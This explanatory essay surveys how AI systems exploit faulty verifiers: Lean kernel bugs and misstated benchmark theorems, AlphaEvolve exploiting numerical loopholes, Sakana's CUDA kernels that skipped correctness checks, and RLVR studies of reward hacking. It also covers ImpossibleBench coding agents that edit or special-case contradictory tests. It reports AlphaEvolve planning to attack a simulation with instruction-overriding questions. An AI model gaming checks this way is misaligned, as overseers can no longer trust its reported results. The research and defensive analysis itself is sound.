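DeepSeek's benchmark, ProverBench, had many misstated problems. The forum member Alex Meiburg said that about a third of it used axioms. One problem concerned a particular linear function whose value at (1, 0) was 3, but the Lean version declared as an axiom that every linear function had this value there. The function that is 0 everywhere doesn't, so the axiom led to a contradiction, from which anything could be proved. Another member, Niels Voss, looked at three number theory problems and found mistakes in all of them. Many such mistakes don't help a model, because they make a problem impossible. Rute guessed that miniF2F contained more false statements than statements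 that were true for the wrong reason.

A later audit, *ProofGate* by Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu, separated errors in Lean from misstated theorems. It examined 635 released proofs, 438 from DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and 197 from Kimina Prover. All passed the kernel with no placeholders, though 11 of Kimina's relied on the compiler. This conflicts with Rute's earlier description of one of DeepSeek's miniF2F proofs as invalid, unless DeepSeek had since replaced that proof. An automated comparison of the Lean statements with the original wording flagged 15.2% of the DeepSeek items on the miniF2F test set as misaligned. Experts in an earlier study had found a rate within 1.2 percentage points of that. The comparison used a similarity score, which can misjudge individual problems, but the audit suggests that misstated theorems were a far more common weakness in these results than errors in Lean.

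The audit also found that the "released proofs" of a third system, Goedel-Prover-V2, were just the benchmark's statements with placeholders where the proofs should be, so nobody could check the system's proofs.

Readers can guard against a misstated theorem if the statement is short. In August 2026, Anthropic used a team of Claude agents to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The agents worked for 11 days, and the only Lean that humans wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem. Trail of Bits puts the proof's length at 13 million lines, which nobody will read in full. The statement mentions only whole numbers, powers and addition, so a mathematician can check it quickly and rely on the kernel to check the proof. A theorem about newly defined objects is harder to judge, because each definition can contain a mistake that readers miss. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness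 bug* recommends treating formalised definitions with as much suspicion as new axioms.

### How worrying are the kernel errors?

Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a blog post about the Collatz episode, notes that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants as well as Lean. In a December 2025 forum post, Rute (2025) described AI-written proofs that exploit Lean's quirks as rare so far. Most of the 2026 errors required a deliberately malicious metaprogram, and the developers fixed the Collatz error within hours of learning about it. This evidence gives an honest mathematician little reason to fear that the kernel has accepted a mistaken proof.

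The evidence is less reassuring for someone who checks proofs from an AI system under pressure to succeed. Between 22 July and 21 August 2026, the developers issued four releases with kernel fixes, and AI models had helped to find several of the errors. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the Collatz fix, suggested that the errors in the two kernels were found so close together because models had become strong enough to find them. A quick fix helps only after someone reports the error, and an optimiser that found an error during training might keep using it. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* notes that it is unclear whether OpenAI's models found their errors in a deliberate search or by cheating on a task.

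Finding more errors in the kernel could mean that few are left, or that it had many more than people assumed. The release notes don't show which is true, because they don't record how much searching it took to find each error. If similar searches began to take much longer to find an error, that would be better evidence that the kernel was improving.

Max and Thomas, who wrote that post and give only their first names, expect more errors but disagree about whether people will spot the resulting fake proofs. They have bet $256 on it. Max wins if, within a year, someone publishes a flawed AI-generated Lean proof that passes Comparator, and at least two experienced Lean programmers who examine and discuss it take at least 48 hours to discover the flaw. The flaw can be an error in Lean or a subtly misstated theorem.

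Max argues that reinforcement learning consistently produces models that cheat, and that a model able to defeat the kernel and its developers' monitoring could probably fool human reviewers too. Thomas, who writes Lean metaprograms professionally, thinks an exploit would be hard to hide. Reviewers can load the exported text into a fresh copy of Lean without running the attacker's code, then inspect every definition in several ways. For example, the front end rejects the Collatz disproof's faulty definition when it is written out as ordinary source text. Thomas is less confident about very large proofs, where even a small exploit could be hard to find, and he concedes that his analysis barely covers mistakes in the statements that reviewers trust.

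## Evolutionary search against a faulty evaluator

Lean's kernel applies exact rules, and experts have spent years looking for bugs in it. An evolutionary search usually relies on a check that someone wrote in a few hours for one problem, and the check often only approximates the intended rule. The search may run this check on millions of candidates, so even a very rare error can dominate the results.

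Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve is a search of this kind. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and Wagner (2025) applied it to 67 mathematical problems. Their preprint, *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, describes several cases in which it got a high score without solving the problem.

### How AlphaEvolve searches

AlphaEvolve keeps a population of programs. In each round, a language model receives some of the better ones and writes altered versions. An *evaluator*, ordinary code that the user normally supplies, runs and scores each new program. The high scorers become the basis of the next round. The evaluator therefore both guides the search and acts as the verifier.

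Georgiev and colleagues mostly used a *search mode*, in which each program is a search method. The program has a fixed time, say 100 seconds, to try as many mathematical constructions as it can, and is scored on the best one. One slow call to the language model can lead to a search through millions of constructions. A run with a thousand such programs could test a billion constructions with the same evaluator.

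Georgiev and colleagues call the choice of evaluator critical, and the cylinder problem in their preprint shows why testing a solution and guiding the search can conflict. The task is to arrange infinitely long cylinders of equal radius so that each touches all the others. Counting touching pairs would test an arrangement clearly but guide the search poorly, because a near miss would score no better than a wide one. The researchers scored the distances between cylinders instead, and the search became faster and more successful.

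A score based on distances can reward numerical error. Nearly parallel cylinders would have let AlphaEvolve exploit inaccuracies in the calculation, so the evaluator also required every contact to lie inside a cube with sides of 100 units. AlphaEvolve reduced the total error to about 10⁻²³ with seven cylinders, which fits an earlier proof that seven is possible, but it never got below 0.003 with eight.

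### Scores that were too good

The first problem the group tried was about the overlap between a curve and a shifted copy of itself. A published proof shows that no curve can score above 0.411. AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and the evaluator estimated the areas numerically. Every time, AlphaEvolve eventually found a highly irregular function that exploited the estimation method and got an impossibly high score.

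Suppose an evaluator estimates the area under a curve by reading its height at 11 evenly spaced points. Its estimate will be zero for a curve that is zero at those points and tall between them. Adding more points shrinks the gaps, but a search that can propose any function can also propose narrower spikes.

Georgiev and colleagues say that if they tried the problem again, they would allow only curves made of flat steps of a fixed width. The area under such a curve is the sum of the heights times the width, so the calculation misses nothing between the sample points. This restricts the candidates instead of improving the evaluator. It may exclude the best curve, but the same restriction had let AlphaEvolve improve the known bounds on several related problems.

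In another problem, the evaluator measured every candidate correctly but filled in the values between them incorrectly. The problem was to find how few triangles a large network can contain when a given share of its pairs of points are linked. AlphaEvolve supplied 100 networks. For each one, the evaluator calculated the share of pairs that were linked and the share of triples that formed triangles, and plotted one against the other. It then joined the plotted points with straight lines and measured the area underneath, which AlphaEvolve had to minimise.

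A network with half its pairs linked can be free of triangles, while one with two-thirds linked must have at least 22.2% of the possible triangles. A straight line between these two points gives 11.1% when 58.3% of pairs are linked, but the true minimum there is 11.9% because the real curve bulges upward. AlphaEvolve chose its networks so that the lines cut off as much of the bulges as possible, and the area under the lines came out smaller than the mathematical optimum.

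The repair relies on the fact that removing links can't create triangles, and adding links raises the share of triangles by at most three times the rise in the share of links. Each network therefore sets an upper limit on the minimum share of triangles at other shares of links. When 58.3% of pairs are linked, the network with half its pairs linked gives a limit of 3 × 8.3%, or 25%, and the network with two-thirds linked gives 22.2%. The evaluator takes the lower limit, 22.2%. This is far above the true minimum of 11.9%, but the estimate can never fall below the true value. To improve its score, AlphaEvolve had to supply a real network with close to 58.3% of its pairs linked, and with this evaluator it converged on the correct curve.

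### Exact arithmetic and cautious estimates

Rounding can create loopholes too. In one problem, a function must never be negative beyond a certain point, and the closer that point is to zero, the better the answer. If rounding hides a tiny negative dip far out, the answer looks better than it is. Georgiev and colleagues compared a fast evaluator, which they call leaky, that used rounded numbers with a slower one that used exact fractions. In a related problem on packing spheres, they had to use extended precision and exact fractions.

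When an exact calculation is too slow, an evaluator can give a deliberately low estimate. The moving sofa problem is to find the largest shape that can travel round a corner in a corridor, and the group also tried a three-dimensional version with two turns. AlphaEvolve proposed a path, and the evaluator removed every part of the shape that would leave the corridor. An evaluator that checked only at separate moments could miss a part that passed through a wall between checks, so the group moved the shape in very small steps and counted only the cells that provably stayed inside throughout. This gave a volume of at least 1.81, compared with a best estimate of 1.84. Even the lower figure is above the estimated volumes of the two earlier candidates, 1.74 and 1.77.

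Trivial solutions need a different remedy, because the evaluator may be measuring them correctly. One problem is whether every convex polygon has a corner with no four other corners at the same distance from it. A search for a counterexample can make distances nearly equal by crowding corners together. The group divided each error by the square of the shortest side, so crowding made the score worse. AlphaEvolve didn't find a counterexample, but any claimed one would still have needed an exact check, so this soft constraint was acceptable for steering the search.

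### The results on 67 problems

According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), AlphaEvolve slightly improved on the best known solution for 23 of the 67 problems, matched it for 36, and fell short on the other eight. Javier Gómez-Serrano told the magazine that an expert could have obtained any one of the results in a few months, but that his group, who were not experts in many of the fields, took a day or two for each.

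The loopholes don't make these results doubtful as a whole, because other people can usually check the output, such as a set of whole numbers or a list of coordinates, without trusting the search. Some mathematicians have since improved on the published constructions. But the evidence is stronger for some results than for others. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve raised the number of equal spheres known to fit around a central one from 592 to 593. The computed arrangement has a tiny rounding error, but a mathematical argument shows that an exact one exists nearby. For another problem, about spreading points evenly over a sphere, the group accepted any arrangement with an error below 10⁻⁸. They call these high-precision candidates and leave the proof that exact ones exist to future work.

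For one problem they also used another AI system, AlphaProof, to produce a formal proof in Lean. This worked only because the proof was fairly elementary.

### Why most acceptances can be false

Suppose an evaluator wrongly accepts one candidate in 100,000, and one candidate in a million is a genuine improvement. These rates are invented because Georgiev and colleagues describe individual loopholes but not how often they occurred. A million candidates would produce about ten false accepts and one genuine improvement. Only about 9% of accepted candidates would be genuine improvements, even though the evaluator correctly rejects 99.999% of bad candidates.

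If *g* is the rate of genuine improvements and *f* the rate of false accepts, and the evaluator never rejects a genuine improvement, the genuine share is

*g* ÷ (*g* + *f*).

The number of candidates doesn't appear in this formula, so a longer search finds more of both kinds in the same proportion. Only a change in the rates can improve that proportion.

| False accepts per million candidates | Genuine improvements per million | Genuine share of acceptances |
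|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 9% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 91% |

A second check that passes only one in 100 of the false accepts would leave 0.1 false accepts for each genuine improvement, moving the search from the first row to the last. As with a second Lean kernel, this works only if the two checks don't share errors. Recomputing the score in exact fractions will expose a candidate that relied on rounding, but a slightly finer grid may miss the same spike as the coarse one.

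The calculation treats the candidates as independent draws with fixed rates, as if the search picked them blindly from one large pool. On that assumption, a million candidates may well contain no genuine improvement, but they will almost certainly contain at least one false accept, since the chance of none is about 1 in 22,000.

### How directed search makes it worse

AlphaEvolve's search is guided rather than random. In search mode, a program's score is the score of its best construction. If a program tries a million constructions at the rates above, the evaluator will almost certainly accept at least one invalid construction, and if that one has the highest score, the program's score is false.

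The language model then produces variations on the high scorers. If one in 100 variations on a false accept keeps the flaw, 10,000 such variations would contain about 100 false accepts, compared with an average of 0.1 in 10,000 blind draws. Training the language model itself on the scores would also change how often it produces false accepts.

Directed search also raises the rate of genuine improvements, so it doesn't always increase the share of false ones. But a false score is limited only by the flaw in the evaluator, so it can beat the true optimum and is often selected over a genuine score for the next round. This is how AlphaEvolve exceeded the best possible area in the triangle problem.

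In that problem, the group noticed the mistake because the true optimum was already known and the score was impossible. Open problems often have no known limit close to the record, so a false accept that slightly beats the record can look like a small discovery. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) presents a benchmark of unsolved problems in which programs check the answers and no problem requires a formal proof. A model could therefore get credit for a discovery it hadn't made if one of those programs had an error.

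Rejecting every surprising result would also be a mistake. Georgiev and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to confirm their belief about which constants make a certain polynomial inequality true. Its result differed slightly from what they expected. When they inspected the polynomials it had produced, they realised they had overlooked one of the problem's conditions. They conjectured two stronger inequalities, which another mathematician later proved.

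### The AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which combines language models with evolutionary search to write *CUDA kernels*. These are small programs that run on graphics processors and are unrelated to Lean's kernel. The company claimed that they ran 10 to 100 times as fast as ordinary code in PyTorch, a standard machine learning library. The original report, by Lange and others, called its collection of kernels a "Verified CUDA Kernel Dataset".

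Clark (2025), in *Import AI 401*, reports that a Twitter user examined some of the kernels and found that they exploited flaws in the evaluation. Sakana then published a correction, quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*. The company said that its system had found a flaw in how the evaluation code handled memory, which in a number of cases "allowed it to avoid checking for correctness", as well as other loopholes in the benchmark's tasks. Sakana apologised, said it had closed many of the loopholes and promised a revised paper.

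A flaw of this kind is especially damaging when the score measures speed. Suppose the standard code takes 100 milliseconds and a well-written kernel takes 50, a twofold gain. A kernel that does no work might finish in 1 millisecond. If it passes the correctness check, it appears to be 100 times faster than the standard code and ranks above every kernel that does the computation.

Another difference is that the candidate and the evaluator weren't properly separated here, whereas the evaluator in the mathematical problems made poor approximations. A kernel that can affect the memory its evaluator reads is part of the trusted base, like the compiled files that two of Lean's checking tools loaded.

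Later work on kernels uses stricter checks. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, a revision of the benchmark that Sakana had used, lists common ways of cheating. One is to submit a kernel that does no work, which can pass because of how the evaluation code reuses memory. Another is to call an existing library instead of writing a kernel. This can produce correct output, so a better correctness check wouldn't catch it, and the rules have to define what counts as a kernel. The lab also explains how to judge whether a claimed speed-up is plausible. A graphics processor can move and process only so much data per second, so anyone can calculate a minimum time for a task and reject claims that beat it.

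*Kevin* (2025), a project that trained a model to write kernels on 180 tasks, also found that the model often cheated, for example by copying the reference code. Its developers studied the model's failures and added strict rules against them, though such rules target tricks that someone has already noticed.

*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* uses a more general method. It follows thousands of attempts by AI agents to improve code against a quick test, then scores the code on tasks the agents couldn't access. A gain that appears only on the quick test is probably not real. The hidden scores stay informative only while nobody uses them to choose between versions of the code. If developers ran the search many times and kept the version with the best hidden score, they would start to favour errors in the hidden evaluation too.

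### Selection without an intention to deceive

Selection on the score is enough to preserve kernels that the evaluator wrongly accepts, even without any intent to deceive. A search that made random changes to kernels and kept the fastest ones that passed would also keep a kernel that did nothing, if it ever produced one. A language model reaches such candidates sooner because it writes working code. Looking for signs of bad intent would therefore miss many false accepts. Checking whether the evaluator passes a kernel that does nothing would test for this flaw directly.

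In one experiment, AlphaEvolve explicitly planned to cheat. It had to solve a logic puzzle with three doors and prizes of up to $110 by writing questions for three guards, some of whom might lie. Cheap language models played the guards. AlphaEvolve soon found a strategy that guarantees $110, but it averaged only $83 because the guards misunderstood the complicated questions. Clearer wording raised the average to $94. AlphaEvolve then proposed in its notes to attack the simulation instead of solving the puzzle. It wrote questions presented as overriding the guards' instructions, and the last of these questions earned the full $110.

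The evaluator had given a correct strategy a low score, so a trick could score higher. The plan in the notes may have helped AlphaEvolve find the winning question sooner, but the evaluator scored only the money. It would have given the same question $110 even if the wording had come about by chance.

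## Training a language model against an imperfect verifier

AlphaEvolve's search left the underlying language model unchanged. *Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards* (RLVR) uses the verifier's decisions to update the model itself, so a false accept can also affect the model's answers to other questions.

### How passing answers become likelier

Developers use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) mainly for mathematics and programming, where a program can compare an answer with a known solution or run code against tests. In a common version, the model writes several answers to a question, say eight, and the verifier gives each a reward of 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail. The training software subtracts the group's average from each reward. If two of the eight pass, the average is 0.25, so the passing answers get 0.75 and the others −0.25. The software then adjusts the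 model's parameters to make answers with positive values more likely and those with negative values less likely. If all eight pass, or all eight fail, every value is 0 and the model learns nothing from that question.

A false accept, which is a wrong answer that the verifier passes, earns the same reward as a correct answer. Suppose 9% of a model's answers are correct, 1% are false accepts and the verifier rejects the other 90%. The simplest assumption is that training multiplies the probability of every passing answer by the same factor. Passing answers start at 10% of the total, so this factor can reach 10, which would make 90% of answers correct and 10% false accepts. Correct answers and undetected errors would both be ten times as common as before. False accepts would still make up 10% of passing answers, as in a blind search with fixed rates.

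Some training methods aim to multiply the probabilities of all passing answers to a question by the same factor. One is to collect the passing answers and train the model to imitate them. Another is RLVR with a *KL penalty*, which penalises the model for moving away from its original probabilities. The best trade-off between reward and penalty has this result. On this account, the trained model only inherits false accepts from the original model. The preprint *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) contrasts this with a rival account, in which training amplifies them. It points out that real training takes small steps, often with little or no KL penalty, and that a model uses the same parameters for every question.

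### The commoner answer gains

A model with only three possible answers shows how small steps can change the result. It has one adjustable score for each answer, and a formula called *softmax* turns the scores into probabilities: each answer's probability is *e* to the power of its score, divided by the total for all three. Write *c* for the probability of the correct answer, *f* for that of the false accept and *P* for *c* + *f*, the chance of passing. An ordinary policy gradient changes each score in proportion to its effect on *P*:

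- correct answer: *c*(1 − *P*)
- false accept: *f*(1 − *P*)
- rejected answer: −*P*(1 − *P*).

With the starting figures above, these are 0.081, 0.009 and −0.090. The correct answer gets nine times as large a push as the false accept because the model learns from its own answers and gives the correct one nine times as often. The logarithm of the ratio *f*/*c* therefore changes at the rate

(1 − *P*)(*f* − *c*),

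so whichever passing answer is commoner gains on the other. By the time 90% of answers pass, about 88.8% are correct and only 1.2% are false accepts, which is better than the simple assumption predicts. But if the model starts with 1% correct answers and 9% false accepts, it ends with 1.2% correct and 88.8% false.

The most common single answer gains, and it may not belong to the most common type. If the 9% consisted of 18 different correct answers at 0.5% each, a single false answer at 1% would be more common than any of them and would gain on them all.

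Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), who give the three-answer example in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, a September preprint, don't claim that every neural network behaves this way. Their general condition allows for answers that share parameters. For each type of answer, let **s** be the average direction in which to move the parameters to make such answers likelier, and let *q* be the false share of passing answers. That share grows when

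(**s**_false − **s**_correct) · (**s**_correct − **s**_rejected) + *q* |**s**_false − **s**_correct|² > 0.

Moya and colleagues call the term containing *q* the *hack bias*. It is never negative, and it increases as false accepts become more common, so growth in false accepts can cause further growth. The other term, *leakage*, is positive if whatever makes correct answers more likely than rejected ones also makes false accepts more likely than correct ones. In the three-answer model, leakage is −1 and hack bias is 2*q*, so the false share grows only if it is already above half. In a language model, leakage can be positive, and then even a small share of false accepts can grow.

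Accuracy can rise even as the false share grows. If the pass rate rises from 10% to 20% while the false share rises from 10% to 30%, correct answers still increase from 9% to 14%. If the pass rate later rises from 80% to 90% while the false share rises from 30% to 50%, correct answers fall from 56% to 45%. This second pattern, in which reward rises while performance on the real task gets worse, is usually called *reward hacking*. In a simulation by Moya and colleagues, accuracy improved when the false share started at 10%, improved and then declined when it started at 30%, and declined throughout when it started at 50%.

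They also tested a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B. It had to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules, but the verifier checked only the last two digits of the answer. Each prompt contained a hint with the right last two digits and a wrong beginning, so copying the hint earned the full reward. Before RLVR, the model learned to imitate a mixture of 30% correct answers, 30% false accepts and 40% rejected answers. After 20 rounds of RLVR, 99.4% of its answers to test questions passed, but only 2.2% were correct. In the three-answer model, correct answers and false accepts would have stayed equally common after an equal start. False accepts presumably took over here because copying a hint was easier to learn than applying the rules.

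### What the training record can't reveal

The rewards in that experiment did not show that anything was wrong. Moya and colleagues prove that even a complete record of the training, including every answer, reward and parameter, is not enough to detect false accepts. A second run could use the same verifier, questions and random choices for a task in which every passing answer really is correct. The verifier would give the same rewards, so the software would make the same updates and the two records would be identical. No program could determine from the records alone which run contains false accepts, however long the runs were.

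The same reasoning limits attempts at repair. If the labels are swapped, the passing answers that were correct become false accepts and the false accepts become correct, but the record stays the same. An update that suppresses false accepts under one labelling therefore suppresses correct answers under the other. The proof shows that no repair is guaranteed to work, though one may still succeed on a particular task. For example, someone who knows the replacement rules could read the answers and spot the copied hints.

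Moya and colleagues propose a remedy that uses this kind of outside knowledge. An *audit* checks whether a passing answer is really correct. If the software simply makes the audited false accepts less likely, it can also suppress correct answers that resemble them, and in a simulation this initially reduced both. Their *projected audit correction* therefore removes the part of the adjustment that would change how fast the pass rate grows. Since every passing answer is either correct or a false accept, reducing false accepts without slowing the pass rate's growth increases correct answers by the same amount.

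On the digit task, the correction raised accuracy to 97.2% when audits covered every passing answer, and to 95.2% when they covered a random quarter. The theorem supporting the correction assumes that the verifier never rejects a correct answer, that the audits cover all the false accepts the model might produce, and that the correction is strong enough to outweigh the effect of the reward. The audits in the experiment were quick and accurate because the digit task has known answers. Where an audit takes an expert an hour, even a quarter of the passing answers may be far too many to check.

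### Why accuracy before training is a poor guide

Developers usually judge a verifier by its error rate on a set of sample answers. Suppose a verifier wrongly accepts any answer that contains a certain word, and one wrong answer in 1,000 contains it. The false-accept rate is 0.1%. If the model learns to use the word every time, the rate rises to 100%, although nobody has changed the verifier.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, studied this effect by building faults into a verifier for sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. When the verifier made a moderate number of random errors, training took longer but reached similar accuracy. A model can't learn to cause random errors, and correct answers still pass more often than wrong ones. When the verifier consistently rejected correct answers written in a certain format, the model learned to avoid that format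 and then improved as usual.

Consistent false accepts did more harm. When the verifier accepted near misses, almost all of the model's wrong answers soon became near misses. By about step 50 nearly every answer passed, which left little to learn from, and accuracy stopped short of its usual level. Accepting any answer that contained "Certainly" had a similar effect, but accepting any that contained "python" reduced accuracy to almost zero. The model could begin with "Certainly" and still do the sum, but to include "python" it began writing code-like text followed by an arbitrary number. Both faults involve a single word, and an error rate measured beforehand wouldn't show which one would make the model stop doing the arithmetic.

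The harm done by a fault in the verifier depends largely on whether the model can find it. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of such experiments, describes one in which training against a pass-or-fail judge collapsed in five of ten runs. Of the outputs the judge wrongly accepted, 88% were empty, and a test set of ordinary answers might well contain no empty ones. Reinforcement learning can also amplify cheating that was rare in the examples a model first learned from. In another experiment, only 1.2% of those examples contained cheating, but two of the six models, both from the Qwen family, began cheating within 100 steps of reinforcement learning and their true performance collapsed. The other four cheated little or not at all.

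Robotics researchers face the same problem. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of roughly 150 verifiers for robots, distinguishes between using a verifier's scores to select recordings and using them as a training reward. Occasional errors average out when the verifier filters recordings that robots made without access to its scores. But when the scores are the reward, training pushes the robot towards whatever situations the verifier scores too highly, and one reachable set of such situations can be enough to make the scores useless.

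A statistical error margin has the same weakness. Like the margin on the power scheduler's cost estimate, it holds only for cases that resemble the calibration data. Training changes the cases, so a correction can stop working after the next round of training.

### Seven faulty verifiers and an exact score

In most of these experiments, researchers could check the answers but not the reasons given for them. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues built a task in which a program can score the reasons exactly (*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, preprint, November 2026). A set of rules allows or blocks an action by an AI agent, based on ten features such as the user's role, the type of data and the destination. A language model with 4 billion parameters is given the decision and has to explain it.

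Because there are only 124,416 combinations of features, a program can try them all and find each *minimal sufficient reason*, a set of features that determines the decision whatever the other features are, and that would no longer do so if any feature were removed. The exact score combines precision, the share of cited features that belong to such a reason, with recall, the share of a reason that the explanation cites. If a minimal sufficient reason has three features and an explanation cites those three and five others, recall is 1, precision is 0.375 and the combined score is 0.55.

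Arunkumar and colleagues then made seven kinds of faulty verifier, each with one defect. They trained the same model against each for 150 steps. The exact program scored every explanation too, but its scores did not influence the training. The model's true score on 96 held-out cases was 0.731 at the start. The table shows the score at the end, with two figures where they ran the training twice.

| Verifier | Defect | Selection error | Scores on average | True score after training |
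|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | None | 0 | Correct | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Sufficiency | Checks only whether the cited features settle the decision | 0.209 | Too high | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall only | Ignores irrelevant features | 0.193 | Too high | 0.692 |
| Outcome only | Ignores the reasons altogether | 0.453 | Too high | 0.714 |
| Noisy | Misreads each feature with 15% probability | 0.192 | Too low | 0.678, 0.648 |
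| Coarse | Can't tell some related features apart | 0.036 | Too high | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Outdated | Lacks one of the rules | 0.066 | Too low | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Language-model judge | Relies on another model to identify the cited features | 0.090 | Too low | 0.865 |

The sufficiency verifier produced the clearest case of reward hacking. By the end of the first run, it gave the model 0.940 on the held-out cases, while the true score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. The model had learned to pad its explanations. Citing nearly every feature always settles the decision, so this verifier gave a perfect 1.00 to the late-training explanation above, which includes five irrelevant features. The explanations didn't get longer, so a monitor that checked only length would have missed the padding.

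The outcome-only verifier failed differently, by passing every explanation because each contained the right decision. As a result, the model learned nothing in 137 of the 150 steps. Noise weakened the training signal but gave the model no flaw to exploit. The outdated verifier gave scores well below the true ones but did little or no harm, because training compares the answers in a group and this verifier usually ranked them correctly.

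### Auditing the verifier before training

The selection errors in the table come from an audit that doesn't involve the model being trained. Arunkumar and colleagues wrote explanations of known quality for 60 cases. Some cited the right features, some cited only half of them, some cited all ten features, and others cited only irrelevant features or gave the wrong decision. A verifier's *selection error* is how often it scores the worse of two explanations higher, with ties counting as half an error. They also recorded whether each verifier's scores were too high on average, which makes it *optimistic*, or too low.

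Unlike an ordinary error rate, this audit covers outputs that the untrained model may rarely produce. Before any model had learned to pad its explanations, the examples that cite all ten features showed that the sufficiency verifier rewards padding. But an audit can find only the faults that its designers think to test for. The arithmetic verifier's audit would have missed the fault involving the word "python" if none of its answers had contained that word. An audit also needs true scores for its examples, and in most fields people would have to supply those scores.

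The table's figures come from an audit that Arunkumar and colleagues ran after these training runs, on the same family of rules. An earlier audit on a single set of rules had already given 0.208 for sufficiency and 0.504, no better than a coin toss, for outcome only. The language-model judge was a more informative test. Its scores looked too high when training began, so the researchers informally expected reward hacking. However, the audit indicated little danger, and in the single run with this judge the model finished level with the exact control.

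When they repeated the experiment with different software, and in some runs a different model, the sufficiency verifier did harm in all ten runs, and in seven the harm exceeded two standard errors. But the true score ended only 0.017 to 0.096 below the control's, compared with about 0.218 in the original runs. None of the explanations they tested accounted for the difference, so the audit can identify a dangerous verifier but can't yet predict how much harm it will do.

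The advice to prefer a strict verifier to an optimistic one has weaker support. In the table, the noisy verifier's scores were too low on average, yet it did about as much harm as the recall-only one. The optimistic verifiers look worse only after adjusting for the steps in which the model learned nothing. With that adjustment, they did 2.3 times as much harm for the same selection error in the original runs and 3.2 times as much in the repeat, where the uncertainty range was 1.0 to 10.5.

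### What the other remedies cost

A stricter check can help, but reducing the number of errors doesn't always improve training. Sufficiency and recall scores stop rewarding padding if they also penalise irrelevant features, which is an easy change once someone has noticed the fault. A better general-purpose verifier takes more compute, because it has to run on every answer. In one experiment in *Checking the Checkers*, the best reward was 0.704 with a verifier of 4 billion parameters and 0.871 with one of 30 billion. Egashira and colleagues, however, found that a lopsided pattern of false accepts around the right answer could make training collapse, while a symmetrical pattern, which had a higher error rate, only made it level off. Removing the false accepts on just one side of the right answer could therefore be worse than leaving them all in place.

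Limiting how far the model may change takes little compute and does not require knowing the right answers. A KL penalty limits how much more common false accepts can become, but a penalty strong enough to make that limit tight also prevents the model from learning much. It restricts the size of a change regardless of direction, so it holds back correct answers too. Moya and colleagues show that a related penalty, which pulls the ratio between the probabilities of two passing answers back to its starting value, can undo an improvement. If the model has come to favour the correct answer over a false one that also passes, the penalty makes the false one more likely again.

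*Abstention* lets the model say "I don't know", which also gives it an honest way out of an impossible task, such as satisfying tests that contradict a specification. In an experiment in *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), a correct answer to a school mathematics problem earned 1, abstaining earned 0 and a wrong answer cost a penalty *λ*. A model that is right with probability *p* gains from answering, on average, if

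*p* − *λ*(1 − *p*) > 0.

The model was right 70.1% of the time, so answering and abstaining had the same expected reward when the penalty for a wrong answer was 2.34. After training with a quarter of that penalty, the model abstained on only 1% to 3% of held-out problems. After training with a penalty of four times 2.34, it abstained on at least 99%, including every problem it had previously solved in eight out of eight attempts. At that penalty, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining whenever the model is more than about 90% likely to be right, so it should have kept answering those problems, but it had learned to abstain in general instead of judging each one.

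Abstention also does not directly address false accepts, because a wrong answer that passes the verifier still earns 1. *Abstain-R1* (2026) tries to make abstaining more useful on unanswerable questions. The model earns 0.3 for abstaining and another 0.7 if it correctly explains what is missing. A second language model judges the explanation, so most of the reward depends on another verifier that may also be faulty.

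Wan and colleagues recommend keeping some verifiers out of training. Developers score the model at the start and end of training with both the training verifier and a panel of withheld ones, then divide the panel's gain by the training verifier's. If the training score rises from 0.50 to 0.90 and the panel's from 0.50 to 0.60, the ratio is 0.25, meaning that the panel's gain is a quarter of the training verifier's. A negative ratio means the panel's score fell while the training score rose. They also recommend measuring the training verifier's error rate on outputs from the start and end of training, using the same labelling method, to show how much training has increased it. At the time of the survey, nobody had made such measurements for a learned robot verifier under training.

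The panel requires extra verifiers that developers can't use for training or, as with the hidden scores for code agents, for choosing between versions of the model. It can reveal reward hacking but doesn't correct it, and it may miss the same faults as the training verifier. Arunkumar and colleagues tested their models on five real access policies not used in training. The model that had learned to pad still cited nearly every feature, yet it got the highest combined score of the six models compared, 0.779, though the differences were within statistical error. On these policies, the combined score penalised padding only lightly, and the fault was visible only in the separate figures for recall (0.965) and precision (0.702).

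## Coding agents given tests that contradict the specification

Training rewards a model for whatever its verifier passes, including false accepts, and the model will encounter other faulty verifiers after deployment. A *coding agent* is a language model that edits files, runs programs and submits code with little supervision. Its verifier is usually a set of automated tests, and programmers make mistakes in tests. When a test contradicts the specification, the agent can satisfy one or the other, but not both.

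In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) take tasks from existing coding benchmarks and change the tests to contradict the specification, so that no honest solution can pass. The instructions tell the agent to put the specification first, so every pass is a violation. Zhong and colleagues can therefore measure cheating by counting passes, without reading each passing solution to judge whether the agent earned the pass, as somebody would have to on ordinary tasks. They call the result the cheating rate, and the ideal score is zero.

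### A function that should return 4

In an invented example, a function must double its input, so it should return 4 when given 2, but one of its tests passes only if it returns 5. The instructions forbid changing the tests. The table compares four things an agent might do.

| Response | Result for input 2 | Do the tests pass? | Violation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report the conflict and stop | 4, or no code yet | No | No |
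| Submit the correct function and let the test fail | 4 | No | No |
| Change the test so that it demands 4 | 4 | Yes | Yes |
| Special-case the input, returning 5 for 2 only | 5 | Yes | Yes |

The benchmark scores the first two responses equally, but the report is far more useful. Without it, the programmer sees a failed test and may spend an afternoon looking for a bug in correct code.

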